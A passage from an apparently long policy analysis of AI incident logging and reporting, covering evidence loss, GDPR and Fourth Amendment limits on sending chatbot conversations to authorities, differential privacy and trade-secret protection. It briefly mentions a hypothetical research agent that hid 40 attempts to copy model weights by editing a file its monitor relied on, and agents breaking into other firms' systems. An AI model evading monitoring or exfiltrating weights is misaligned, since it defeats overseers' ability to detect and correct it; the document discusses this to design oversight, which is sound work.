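The regulator starts with the harmful outputs and whatever the firm provides. It can build an imitation of the model and show that the behaviour is systematic, but it can't tell whether the fault lies in the model or its inputs. It then learns that the provider has already updated the model.

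Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank the evidence by how quickly it disappears. The contents of the chips' memory may vanish between requests. The full text the model received, including any documents it retrieved, is usually lost unless the company logged it. Stored documents survive longer but change. Weights and training data last longest, but usually only the developer has them. A regulator that arrives late therefore tends to find the short-lived evidence gone and the rest either changed or held by the developer.

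Many companies also build on another firm's model. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) warns that these companies may be unable to get the technical information they need to show compliance, so an authority may have to approach both firms.

According to Dehghantanha and Homayoun, the most important missing tool is a verifiable, timestamped link between an action and the exact model, settings and documents behind it. The delivery agent's log gives its version as 3.2, but that entry would look the same if the supplier had replaced the underlying model overnight under the same name. Even if an investigator tests the right model, a rerun may give a different result, because AI models often choose their words partly at random.

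After an incident, an authority should immediately ask for the full text given to the model, the tool calls and their results, the model version and settings, and a frozen copy of any documents the agent consulted. Dehghantanha and Homayoun have not tried their framework on a collection of real investigations, but asking early takes little effort, and the evidence may not last until a second request.

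### Downloadable models on private machines

The developer of a downloadable model receives no logs from people who run it on their own computers. Ansari notes that a model running on a private machine, outside any network, has no shared monitoring.

For a business that uses a downloaded model openly, the gap is mostly technical. A company that builds a recruitment system on such a model and sells it is a provider under the AI Act, so it will have the same logging duties as any other provider. It could send chain codes to an outsider without the model developer's help, or use something like KNOX, which Duddu and colleagues tested entirely on downloadable models. But the company controls the model, the logging software and the machine, so an authority has fewer independent records to compare with the company's account.

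People who want to hide what they are doing will switch the logging off. They can also retrain the model to remove its built-in safeguards, although Ansari notes that controls outside the model may survive. A bank can still refuse a suspicious payment, and a website can still record an attempted break-in. These outside records may show what an agent did, but they will rarely identify the model or explain its actions. If someone uses a private model only for advice, such as how to make a weapon, there may be no outside record.

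Some networks split a single request among computers in different places. Each operator can then log only part of the activity, and the operators may be in different countries.

Ansari's fallback is to govern the chips that run the models. An authority could use sales records to find out who has enough hardware to run a very large model, but not what the model did. The records would be even less useful for smaller models, which can run on an ordinary home computer.

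## When may users' conversations be sent to an authority?

The developer of a hosted chatbot holds detailed logs of users' conversations, including their questions about illnesses, debts, marriages and legal trouble. Developers have no such logs when people run models on their own computers. EFF, an American digital-rights group, compares a single chat thread to a handwritten diary. Chat logs have less protection than many users might expect. Best Lawyers reports that a federal judge in Manhattan refused to give a defendant's conversations with Claude the privilege that conversations with a lawyer would have.

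A behaviour log can also describe people who never used the system. The delivery agent's log contains the manager's instruction and 212 customers' records, and a recruitment system's log is mostly about applicants. A log from a developer's internal test usually contains far less about people, unless the agents break into another company's systems and take its customers' data. Privacy law is therefore a bigger obstacle to reporting on public chatbots than to reporting on incidents inside a laboratory.

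Two hypothetical laws illustrate the limits on sending users' conversations to an authority. One would require a chatbot provider to send every conversation to a supervisory authority as it happens. The other would require the provider to report serious incidents within 72 hours and attach the parts of the conversations that explain them.

### European Union

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person, and it binds both the company that sends the data and the authority that receives it. Under Article 6, a company may process personal data to meet a legal obligation, but the law that creates the obligation must serve a public interest and be proportionate to it. Article 9 adds stricter conditions for data about health, religion, politics or sex life, all of which come up in conversations with chatbots. Under Article 5, companies and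 authorities must have a specific purpose for using the data and use no more than they need for it (data minimisation).

An incident report can meet these conditions fairly easily. Suppose a chatbot tells a suicidal user how much of a painkiller would be fatal. The authority needs that exchange, the model version and the results of any safety checks, but not the user's name or unrelated conversations.

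The closest European precedent for a recurring feed of data to an authority is a request that Latvia's tax authority sent to a car-sales website in August 2018. According to Horten's *EU judgment Tax authorities must comply with GDPR in connection with controls*, the request was to restore the authority's access to vehicle identification numbers and to provide information on every passenger-car advert from the previous seven weeks. If the website could not restore access, the authority wanted new data every month.

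The Court of Justice of the European Union's *‘SS’ SIA v Valsts ieņēmumu dienests* (2022) allowed such demands within limits. Wahl (2022) explains in *CJEU Rules on Scope of GDPR for Tax Authority Requests* that the authority could ask only for data necessary for its specific purpose, covering no longer a period than strictly necessary. The authority also had to be able to show that it had tried to minimise the data. According to Eubelius' *Information requested by the tax authorities* (2022), a company risks breaking the GDPR itself if it hands over data without checking the request. An AI provider would therefore need to check an authority's request before handing over users' conversations.

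The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects private conversations more strongly than car adverts, which sellers publish for strangers to read. Article 7 covers private life and communications, and Article 8 covers personal data. A law may limit these rights only if the limit is necessary and proportionate and leaves the essence of the right intact.

In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the Court of Justice struck down an EU directive that made phone and internet companies keep records of who contacted whom, when and from where, for six months to two years. The directive covered practically everyone in Europe, including people with no connection to crime, and did not require a court or independent body to approve access. The Court found this disproportionate even though the companies did not have to keep the content of any call or message.

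The Court said that the directive left the essence of the right to private life intact because it gave authorities no access to what people had said. A year later, in *Schrems*, the Court held that a law giving authorities general access to the content of electronic communications does violate that essence. No public interest can justify such a law. Sending authorities every user conversation would face the same objection.

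*La Quadrature du Net* (2020) allowed some exceptions for records without content. A government may order companies to keep everyone's traffic and location data while it faces a serious, genuine threat to national security, but only for a limited time and subject to independent review. To fight serious crime, it may order this only for particular groups or places. In *Privacy International*, decided the same day, the Court held that governments may not require companies to send everyone's traffic and location data to security agencies, even for national security.

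A government probably couldn't avoid these rulings by arguing that they concern phone and internet companies, and that someone typing to a chatbot isn't communicating with another person. In *La Quadrature du Net*, the Court also applied its ban on indiscriminate retention to companies that host online content, using the GDPR instead of the telecoms rules.

The continuous feed would therefore almost certainly be unlawful in the EU. A feed of agents' tool calls, without names or message text, would be much more likely to be lawful. The AI Act's six-month storage rule is also easier to justify legally, because it covers only high-risk systems, leaves the logs with the companies, and requires the authority to give reasons before it sees them. *Data-driven Public Administration and the GDPR* (Mikiver and Siitam, 2024) distinguishes an authority's request for data from its mass analysis of what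 it obtains, because each step raises its own legal issues. Permission to receive tool-call records would not automatically allow the authority to search them for anything it liked.

### Business records in the United States

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures by the government. Police looking for evidence of a crime usually need a warrant from a judge. Regulators can often get a company's records more easily, but the Supreme Court has set limits.

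In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the US Supreme Court upheld a law that made banks keep records of their customers' transactions and report cash transactions above $10,000, the threshold at the time. It held that keeping the records was not a search, since the government still needed legal process to see them. It found the reports reasonable because they contained limited information about transactions in which the banks had taken part. Two of the six justices in the majority warned that a much broader reporting duty would raise difficult constitutional questions, because people's spending can reveal their beliefs and associations.

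In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the US Supreme Court struck down a city rule that made hotels show their guest registers to the police on demand, because a hotel owner who refused could be punished without first getting a chance to object before a neutral decision-maker. Hotels still had to keep the registers. The Court also refused to treat hotels as a "closely regulated" industry, which officials can inspect without a warrant. It had recognised only four such industries: selling alcohol, dealing in firearms, mining and running a vehicle scrapyard. A state that wanted to inspect AI logs without prior review would have to persuade the courts to recognise AI as a fifth.

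The nearest American equivalent to a continuous feed is the law challenged in *Airbnb v. New York City* (2019). It would have required home-rental platforms to send the city details of their listings every month, including hosts' names and addresses, so that the city could find illegal short-term rentals. A federal trial judge blocked the law before it took effect, finding that it probably violated the Fourth Amendment because the city was demanding the platforms' user databases without suspecting particular hosts. This was a preliminary ruling that other courts don't have to follow, and the parties settled in 2020.

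The incident report is more like the banks' cash reports, because a defined event triggers it and it contains limited information. The continuous feed looks much more like New York's monthly demand, except that conversations reveal far more than rental listings do.

### Chatrie and the users' own rights

These cases dealt mainly with the rights of companies. Customers had few rights under the "third-party doctrine", which the Supreme Court developed in the 1970s for bank records and dialled phone numbers. Under it, people who voluntarily give information to a company lose their Fourth Amendment protection for that information. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court declined to apply the doctrine to a week of mobile-phone location records, because the records revealed too much about a person's life and nobody can use a mobile phone without creating them.

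The U.S. Supreme Court extended this protection in *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on 29 June 2026. Police investigating a robbery had obtained a "geofence" warrant, which made Google search its users' location histories for phones near the scene. The Court held that acquiring the data was a search, even though the police looked at only two hours of one man's movements and Google held the records.

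Much of the Court's reasoning would also apply to chatbot conversations. The Court compared location history to emails, documents and photographs, which users regard as their own even when a company stores them. The government had argued that users gave up their protection by turning on an optional feature, but the Court answered that almost everything people do on a phone requires a similar step. It also repeated that an order to produce records can count as a search, so lawmakers could not avoid the Fourth Amendment by requiring the company to hand over the data.

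Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result for a different reason. According to Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026), he regards such data as the user's own papers or effects, which the Fourth Amendment explicitly protects. That argument seems even stronger for messages a user wrote.

Solove (2026), in *When Can the Government Get Your Data?*, thinks *Chatrie* dramatically curtails the third-party doctrine and will force a rethink of many kinds of government data gathering. The ruling left open whether the warrant was valid and did not mention chatbots. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) found in May that no federal court appeared to have ruled on whether users can expect privacy in their chatbot histories. But Fallon points to *Commonwealth v. Kurtz*, in which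 Pennsylvania's highest court held that people generally can't expect privacy in unprotected Google search records. *Kurtz* predates *Chatrie*, so its reasoning may not last.

A court might be more lenient towards a safety authority than towards the police, but a daily copy of everyone's conversations would still be hard to defend as reasonable. The incident report carries some risk too, because the Court refused in *Chatrie* to exempt small amounts of data. A safer law would have the provider describe the conversation in its first report, and require the authority to get a court order for the text unless the user had agreed to share it.

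### The Stored Communications Act

The Stored Communications Act, a federal law from 1986, separately limits when communications and data-storage companies may disclose the content of their users' messages. The police generally need a warrant to get that content.

*Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (Pfefferkorn, 2026) argues that the Act covers both users' prompts and chatbots' replies. For more than 20 years, American courts have treated the data that people exchange with websites as electronic communications, even though a computer is on the other end. The federal agent who applied for a 2025 warrant to OpenAI also relied on the Act, though Pfefferkorn admits that the agent may have just copied his usual template. OpenAI's policy is to disclose user content to law enforcement only in response to a warrant or its equivalent.

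A court ruled against OpenAI on this question on 3 December 2026. Victims' families and the government of British Columbia are suing the company over a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in which an 18-year-old ChatGPT user killed eight people. OpenAI cited the Act as a reason to keep the killer's conversations secret. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that Judge Corley found the company had failed to show that the Act applied to ChatGPT. She ordered most of the conversations released on 8 December, apart from those about weapons and explosives. Her finding is weaker than a ruling that the Act never covers chatbots, and other judges may disagree.

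If the Act covers chatbots, a provider generally can't give the government a user's conversation just because a state law requires it, since federal law takes priority. The Act does let providers disclose content voluntarily in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury, and Congress could add an exception for AI incidents. A developer's internal tests are a much smaller problem, because the developer can consent to disclosing its own messages.

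### The New York Times v. OpenAI

The Fourth Amendment restrains the government, but private opponents in a lawsuit can also demand a company's logs. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023. It wanted ChatGPT conversations that might show people using the chatbot to get around the newspaper's paywall.

In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all the ChatGPT logs it would otherwise have deleted, including "temporary" chats and conversations users had deleted. OpenAI objected that this would break its privacy promises to users. *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court* reports that District Judge Sidney Stein rejected this objection because the user agreement allowed the company to retain data for legal proceedings. The promise to delete had always included this exception, though few users had probably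 noticed it.

One user, Aidan Hunt, asked to join the case because he had sometimes sent OpenAI highly sensitive information, but Judge Wang denied his request (*Judge denies creating "mass surveillance program" harming all ChatGPT users*). *The Surveillance State*, an article by the law firm Falcon Rappaport & Berkman, argues that a court seizes users' data when it forces a company to keep what they asked it to delete. *Shultz* weakens that argument, since the Supreme Court found that requiring banks to keep records was not a seizure. But those were the banks' own records of transactions, and no customer had been promised that they would be deleted.

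The order to keep new conversations ended in September 2025, and the dispute moved to which conversations OpenAI had to hand over. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, the newspaper first demanded 1.4 billion. In November Wang ordered the company to produce 20 million. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) describes these as a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024 that excluded business customers. The sample also left out deleted and temporary chats, according to Anderson Kill.

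OpenAI removed or masked identifying details, and the newspapers' lawyers had to work under confidentiality rules and tight access controls. Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026, finding that Wang had adequately weighed users' privacy against the relevance of the logs, according to MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026). OpenAI had cited an earlier case about wiretapped phone calls, but Jones Walker reports that Stein considered that case different because ChatGPT users had submitted their messages voluntarily. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *Chatrie* six months later, although that case was about police searches, not civil lawsuits.

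In March 2026 Wang ordered the company to produce 88 million more logs, as Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports.

The users whose conversations were in the sample had done nothing to involve themselves in a copyright dispute. A law that made chatbot providers keep conversations for a safety authority would create more material for lawsuits of this kind. Lawmakers could limit this effect by specifying who else may obtain the logs and for what purposes.

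### Removing names and details

A provider can reduce the privacy risk by filtering its logs before sending them. Software can delete names, addresses and account numbers, and drop conversations unrelated to the incident. The authority then has to trust the provider's filter, which may miss personal details or remove the sentence that explains what went wrong.

Pseudonymisation keeps more of the evidence, because investigators can still see that the same person asked about painkillers on Monday and again on Thursday. But the text may identify that person. In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 users, with numbers in place of their names. Reporters at *The New York Times* soon identified user 4417749 as a 62-year-old widow in Georgia, partly because she had searched for people with her surname and for services in her town. Chatbot messages are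 much longer than searches, and for this reason Techdirt's *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* (2025) questioned whether removing identifiers would protect the people in the OpenAI sample.

Coded data may still be personal data under EU law. In September 2025 the Court of Justice held that this depends on whether the recipient has reasonable means of identifying the people concerned. A supervisory authority that can order the provider to hand over the key probably has such means, so the GDPR would still apply to its copy.

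### Counts and differential privacy

The provider could also send numbers instead of text, such as how many users its software flagged for self-harm each day. These counts don't reveal what users wrote, but a count for a small group can still identify someone. If a company has only one night-shift nurse and its count for night-shift nurses rises from zero to one, the authority knows whom the software flagged.

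Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, deals with this problem by adding random noise to each figure. The noise has to be large enough that the published result would look much the same whether or not any one person's data was included. Formally, for any two sets of data D and D′ that differ by one person, and any group of possible results S, the method M must satisfy

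P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S]

P stands for probability, and ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. A smaller ε means more privacy and more noise.

Suppose the true number of flagged users on one day is 1,000, and the provider chooses ε = 0.1. Each user can change the count by at most one, so a standard method adds noise drawn from a Laplace distribution with a scale of 1/ε, or 10. The published figure will then fall between about 970 and 1,030 in 95% of cases. Including any one user changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^0.1, or about 1.105. The authority still learns how common the problem is, but almost nothing about whether a particular person was in the count.

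A continuous feed weakens this protection quickly. If the provider publishes such a figure every day for 30 days and the same person might be in all of them, the basic rule is to add up the ε values, which gives a total of 3 and raises the factor to e³, or about 20. To keep the monthly ε at 0.1, the provider would have to add 30 times as much noise each day. The daily figure could then easily be wrong by 900, which would make it useless for a true count of 1,000, so publishing a single monthly total would work much better.

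Noise also hides rare events. If only three users received instructions for making a weapon, an authority couldn't detect this from a count that is often off by 10 or more. Such cases matter most to an authority concerned about catastrophic risk, so it would still need incident reports. The count also can't be more accurate than the software that flags the conversations.

### Letting the authority's query run on the company's machines

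An authority could instead send the provider a program to run on the provider's own servers, so that the conversations never leave the company. The provider would return only the result, for example the number of conversations in which a certain model version gave dosage advice to someone who had mentioned suicide.

OpenAI similarly offered to search the 20 million conversations itself and give the newspapers those that involved their work. Wang rejected the offer, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) explains that if one side controls the search tools and the index, the other can't check that the results are complete or test a different theory.

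An authority could reduce this problem by writing the query itself and running it in a trusted execution environment, which can prove which program ran. It could also compare the logs with hash codes it had received earlier. Someone independent should still review the queries, because a narrow enough query can identify one person.

In September 2025, federal investigators knew a suspect in a child-exploitation case only by an online username. The suspect had told an undercover agent about asking ChatGPT what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*. The Congressional Research Service reports that the investigators used that question, among others, to get a warrant for the user's name and account details. This is a reverse warrant, like the geofence warrant in *Chatrie*, because it starts with the data and uses it to find a suspect. An authority that could run any query on a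 provider's servers could do the same, perhaps without going to a judge.

### Reuse by the police

Civil-liberties groups worry most about what happens after an authority has the data. A government may create a feed to find dangerous AI behaviour and later use it to find people who asked about drugs, abortion or protests. The history of geofence warrants shows how quickly the police can adopt a new source of data. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016, then 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020, according to the U.S. Supreme Court. Pfefferkorn writes that they eventually made up over a quarter of all the warrants Google received in the United States.

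EFF also argues that people would use chatbots less freely to learn and seek help if they expected the government to read their conversations. Some evidence from other services supports this. Jonathon Penney found in 2016 that visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism fell suddenly after the public learned in 2013 how much internet traffic American intelligence agencies were collecting. A similar reaction would also make the feed less useful, because people with risky questions would move to services the authority couldn't see.

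The police can already get users' conversations from the provider with a warrant, as supporters of reporting can point out. But sending a copy to an authority removes that safeguard if officers can get the copy without a warrant. A reporting law could prevent this by forbidding the authority to share users' conversations with the police, who would still have to go to the provider.

The courts would support some separation. In *Ferguson v. Charleston* (2001), a public hospital tested pregnant patients for cocaine and gave positive results to the police. The Supreme Court held that this required a warrant or the patients' consent, even though the programme's ultimate aim was to get women into treatment. In the EU, the Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that when companies have to keep communications data for national security, the police can't use it to investigate other crimes, even serious ones.

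Legal limits on reuse can also change. American law required the Census Bureau to keep individual answers confidential until Congress suspended that protection in 1942. William Seltzer and Margo Anderson later found that the bureau had given the Secret Service the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in Washington, D.C. This is a strong reason to send an authority as few conversations as possible, because it can't misuse those it never receives.

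Some people think AI companies tell the police too little. OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge killer's account in June 2025, eight months before the shooting, but did not alert the police. The killer opened another account and kept using ChatGPT. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry". A duty to warn the police about a specific, credible threat would address this problem more directly than a continuous feed of logs, because OpenAI had already found the account. It would also avoid sending everyone else's conversations to an authority.

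### Services that keep no logs

Some companies avoid these disputes by not storing the data. When the court ordered OpenAI to stop deleting conversations, the order did not affect business customers with a "zero data retention" agreement. Willison quotes OpenAI's explanation that it never retains their prompts or the answers, so it had nothing of theirs to preserve. In July 2025 Google moved location history from its servers to users' devices, and it told the Supreme Court that it could no longer respond to geofence warrants for that data.

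This protects users very well, but an authority investigating an incident would find no record of it. Lawmakers could accept that for ordinary chatbots and require only alerts from real-time monitoring. For agents, they could require providers to keep a record of each tool call and permission check but let them discard the messages. Even after discarding customers' messages, the lamp shop's provider could then show that its agent had opened the customer database.

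From December 2027, the EU AI Act will require new recruitment systems to produce logs. A provider could still avoid holding the logs by sending them straight to the employer's servers, which would leave the employer with the only copy.

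## How are trade secrets protected after disclosure?

Even with users' names removed, a log can reveal a lot about the company that produced it. A rival that obtained the lamp shop's log could see how the provider instructs its agent, which tools the agent uses, and that the shop is a customer. European and American laws mostly let the authority see such secrets but restrict what it may do with them.

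### What a competitor could learn

| Material in a log | Value to a competitor | Why an authority might need it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model | Tested instructions to copy | The instructions may have caused the behaviour |
| Hidden reasoning | Worked examples for training another model | It may indicate whether the model was deceiving anyone |
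| Tool calls | The agent's design | They show what the agent did |
| Customer identities | A list of sales prospects | Customers may need a warning |
| Evaluation results | The strengths and weaknesses of unreleased models | They show what the developer knew about a risk |
| Ordinary outputs | Training examples | They may be the harm itself |

System prompts are probably among the less valuable of these secrets. Anthropic publishes the ones for its Claude apps, and users have extracted many others. Hidden reasoning is worth more. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in 2024, it cited competitive advantage as one reason for hiding the raw reasoning from users.

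A company can train its own model on a rival's outputs, which is called distillation. In 2023 Stanford researchers trained a small chat model, Alpaca, on 52,000 examples generated with an OpenAI model for less than $500. Two years later, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues greatly improved an open model's mathematical ability with only 1,000 questions and a Google model's reasoning for each. They had chosen those questions carefully, so a few pages of logs attached to an incident report would be a poor substitute. A continuous feed from a popular chatbot would contain enough material to train many models.

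### Article 78 and the Trade Secrets Directive

The main European safeguard is the EU AI Act's *Article 78*, which requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act to keep the information they obtain confidential, specifically including trade secrets and source code. Authorities may request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing risks and using their powers. They must also secure the data and delete it once they no longer need it. The confidentiality duty has applied since 2 August 2025, according to *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, so it was in place well before the logging rules.

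Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that Article 78 favours companies, because regulators must meet a high and undefined standard of necessity while a company can often obstruct access merely by claiming confidentiality. The adopted text only partly supports this criticism. It limits what an authority may request, but it doesn't let a provider refuse a proper request because the answer contains a trade secret. A provider could still dispute whether each field in a log is strictly necessary, and the dispute could last longer than the six months for which the provider must keep the log.

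The EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive doesn't exempt providers from disclosing logs. It protects information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret. But it leaves in force any law that requires companies to disclose such information to the public or to authorities in the public interest. A provider that hands over logs under the AI Act can still say it took reasonable steps to keep them secret, since the authority has a legal duty of confidentiality.

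The Act protects source code more strictly than logs or training data, since authorities can see the code only as a last resort. This is odd if, as Maienza argues in *Trade secrets in the AI era*, an AI system's competitive edge often lies in how the company trained it and not in its source code.

Companies also worry about which other officials will see their information. Article 74 of the EU AI Act requires market surveillance authorities to report annually to the Commission and national competition authorities anything they find that may be relevant to competition law. A log obtained for a safety investigation could therefore contribute to a competition case. Article 78 lets the Commission and member states share confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed a suitable confidentiality agreement. Neither article requires officials to ask the provider before sharing its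 information.

### Redactions and public records in three American states

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lets a developer redact the safety documents it has to publish when this is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without giving the secret away, and keep the unredacted version for five years. New York and Illinois have copied this rule almost word for word.

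The redaction rule covers documents a developer publishes, such as its safety framework, but not the incident reports it sends to the state. All three states instead exempt those reports from public-records law, and the exemption covers the whole report, whether or not it contains a trade secret. If the developer in the earlier example reported in February 2027 that its research agent had edited a monitoring file, a journalist would have no right to obtain any part of the report from any of the three states.

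Officials can still pass the report on to other parts of government. In California they must first "strongly consider" the risk to trade secrets, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the enacted form of SB 315, has the same requirement. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the state's AI office "may consider" that risk when deciding whether to send reports to other governmental entities, but does not have to. The copies it sends remain exempt from New York's public-records law.

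The public would learn nothing official about the research agent until the states published their annual summaries. California and New York would probably cover the incident in reports due from January 2028, eleven months after it happened, and Illinois in one due by January 2029. These summaries are anonymised and must leave out anything that would compromise a trade secret, so if developers report only two or three incidents a year, there may be little left to publish.

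### Exemption 4 and the federal copy

A state can't control public access to copies of records it sends to a federal agency. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request records from the agency, which must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that the government obtained from someone else.

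The Supreme Court made it much easier for companies to rely on this exemption in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop received in food-stamp payments. Under the test most courts then used, the government generally had to show that releasing information it had required a company to provide would cause substantial competitive harm. The Court rejected that test and held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy.

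A frontier developer's logs would easily meet this standard, because developers don't normally publish them. The Court didn't decide whether information can still be confidential if the government never promised to keep it private. A developer that reports voluntarily to the White House task force would therefore be wise to get that promise in writing.

FOIA still allows less secrecy than the state exemptions in one respect, because a federal agency must release any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the exempt part. A requester might get the date and a general description of an incident, with the system prompt blacked out. To withhold the exempt part, the agency must also reasonably foresee that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects, although courts have disagreed about what that means for Exemption 4 since *Argus Leader*.

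### Can disclosure be a taking of property?

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay compensation when it takes private property for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that this requirement can apply to trade secrets.

Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) health and safety data to get permission to sell pesticides. It objected when a new law let the agency publish some of the data and use it to assess competitors' products. The Court's answer depended on what the law had promised when Monsanto submitted each set of data:

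- Before October 1972, the pesticide law promised no confidentiality, so disclosing data from this period was not a taking.
- From 1972 to 1978, the law let companies mark data as trade secrets and promised to protect it. Breaking that promise could be a taking.
- After 1978, companies knew that the agency could publish or use the data. They had accepted those terms in return for permission to sell their products, so there was no taking.

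Even for the middle period, Monsanto's remedy was to seek compensation. It could not stop the EPA from using the data.

A reporting law that gives logs to an authority in confidence should survive this argument fairly easily, particularly if it states from the start what the authority may publish. The risk is greater if lawmakers change the terms later. For example, California now promises to keep incident reports out of its public-records system. If the state repealed that promise and published trade secrets from reports it had already received, a developer could claim compensation.

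Companies can point to two later cases. In 2002 a federal appeals court in Boston struck down a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies submit the ingredients of each brand, because the state could then publish them. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court treated permission to sell a hazardous pesticide as a special benefit that the government can attach conditions to, but said selling raisins was not. A court would have to decide whether offering a chatbot is more like selling a hazardous pesticide or selling raisins.

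### xAI's challenge in California

The courts are now considering a similar argument about California's AB 2013, which requires developers of publicly available generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training data on their websites. The summary must cover 12 topics, including where the data came from, how much there is, and whether the developer bought or licensed it.

xAI sued California's attorney general in December 2025 over the state's training data law, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" (Bloomberg Law, *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025). The company argues that the law takes its property without compensation, is too vague, and violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak. It also says that even a partial list of sources could show rivals which data to collect. California replies that a general description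 is enough to comply, and that xAI has not named any secret such a description would expose.

California has the stronger argument so far. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI are already working to comply. OpenAI's published summary lists only broad categories, such as public material, data from partners and synthetic data, which would be little use to a competitor. But the law doesn't specify how much detail is enough, so xAI has some reason to fear that the state will ask for more.

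Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law on 4 March 2026. He found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, and that the summaries were probably commercial speech, which the government can regulate more easily than other speech. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that a federal appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had not ruled by 28 November. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law for xAI while the case continues, and the law remains in force during the appeal.

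If xAI eventually wins on the property argument, incident reporting should change little, because the incident laws keep reports confidential, whereas AB 2013 requires publication. A win on free speech could matter more. Developers could use it to challenge SB 53's requirement to publish safety frameworks, and perhaps also the duty to write incident reports, since that too forces a company to make statements.

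### Fear of leaks and excessive secrecy

Companies have good reason to worry about leaks, because a secret cannot be made confidential again after a competitor has read it. Logs can leak through theft from an authority's systems or through mistakes by officials and lawyers. In 2023 an American court released scans of Sony documents on which someone had covered the figures with a marker pen. The figures were still legible, and journalists read the budgets of major PlayStation games from them. Each agency that receives a copy of a log adds to the risk.

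Researchers complain that companies and governments keep so much confidential that outsiders can't learn from incidents. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that AI companies control access to information about how their systems are built and how they work. In the car industry, Tesla long refused to release its robotaxi crash narratives. The state laws make the problem worse by exempting entire incident reports from public disclosure, even though the required statement is so short that it need not contain any secrets.

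Companies have a strong case for keeping raw logs secret but a weak one for withholding descriptions of what happened. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face breach disclosed the improvised message board and the June alert, neither of which would help a rival build a better model. Such details are embarrassing and may help someone sue, but that doesn't make them trade secrets. Researchers usually don't need customers' names or the full system prompt if they know which safeguard failed and why.

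### Summaries, time limits and independent review

A law could require a confidential full report and a separate public summary of each incident. For the research agent, the developer might write in the summary that an agent hid 40 attempts to copy a model's weights by editing a file its monitor relied on, and that the file is now read-only. Another developer could check its own monitors the same day. The authority should approve the wording, because the reporting developer would be tempted to write something vaguer.

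Secrecy could also expire, as it already does in security research. Google's Project Zero normally gives a software company 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. For AI incidents, a flaw in a safeguard could stay secret until the developer has fixed it, and test results for an unreleased model could stay secret until its release. Customers' names should stay secret permanently. After 1978, the American pesticide law gave companies ten years of exclusive use of their data on new active ingredients, after which rivals could rely on the data. SB 53 makes developers keep unredacted documents for five years but doesn't require them to publish anything afterwards.

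Someone other than the company could check the redactions, as the European Medicines Agency does for the clinical reports it publishes on new medicines. The manufacturer proposes what to remove as commercially confidential and justifies each proposal, and the agency decides. In *PTC Therapeutics v EMA* (2020), the Court of Justice upheld the agency's decision to release most of a clinical study report, because the company had not explained specifically how releasing the disputed passages would harm it. An AI authority could apply the same standard to a log, but would need staff who can tell a valuable technique from an ordinary one.

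Among AI laws, Illinois's comes closest to requiring a check on whether redactions are justified. The annual audits it requires from 2028 cover the section containing the redaction rule. The auditor can see the unredacted versions of published documents, so it should be able to tell whether a redaction was necessary. To prevent leaks, the developer can require the auditor to read the material on the developer's premises and forbid copying or note-taking.

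The developer must publish the audit report within 30 days of receiving it, but it can redact this report too, and it only has to send the state the redacted copy. If the auditor concluded that a developer had been hiding ordinary safety failures as trade secrets, the developer would initially decide how much of that conclusion the state could read.

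## How is the reporting channel protected from attack?

Confidentiality rules bind officials, auditors and companies, but they don't stop hackers. A channel that gathers logs from many AI companies puts their secrets in one place, so a single breach may expose them all.

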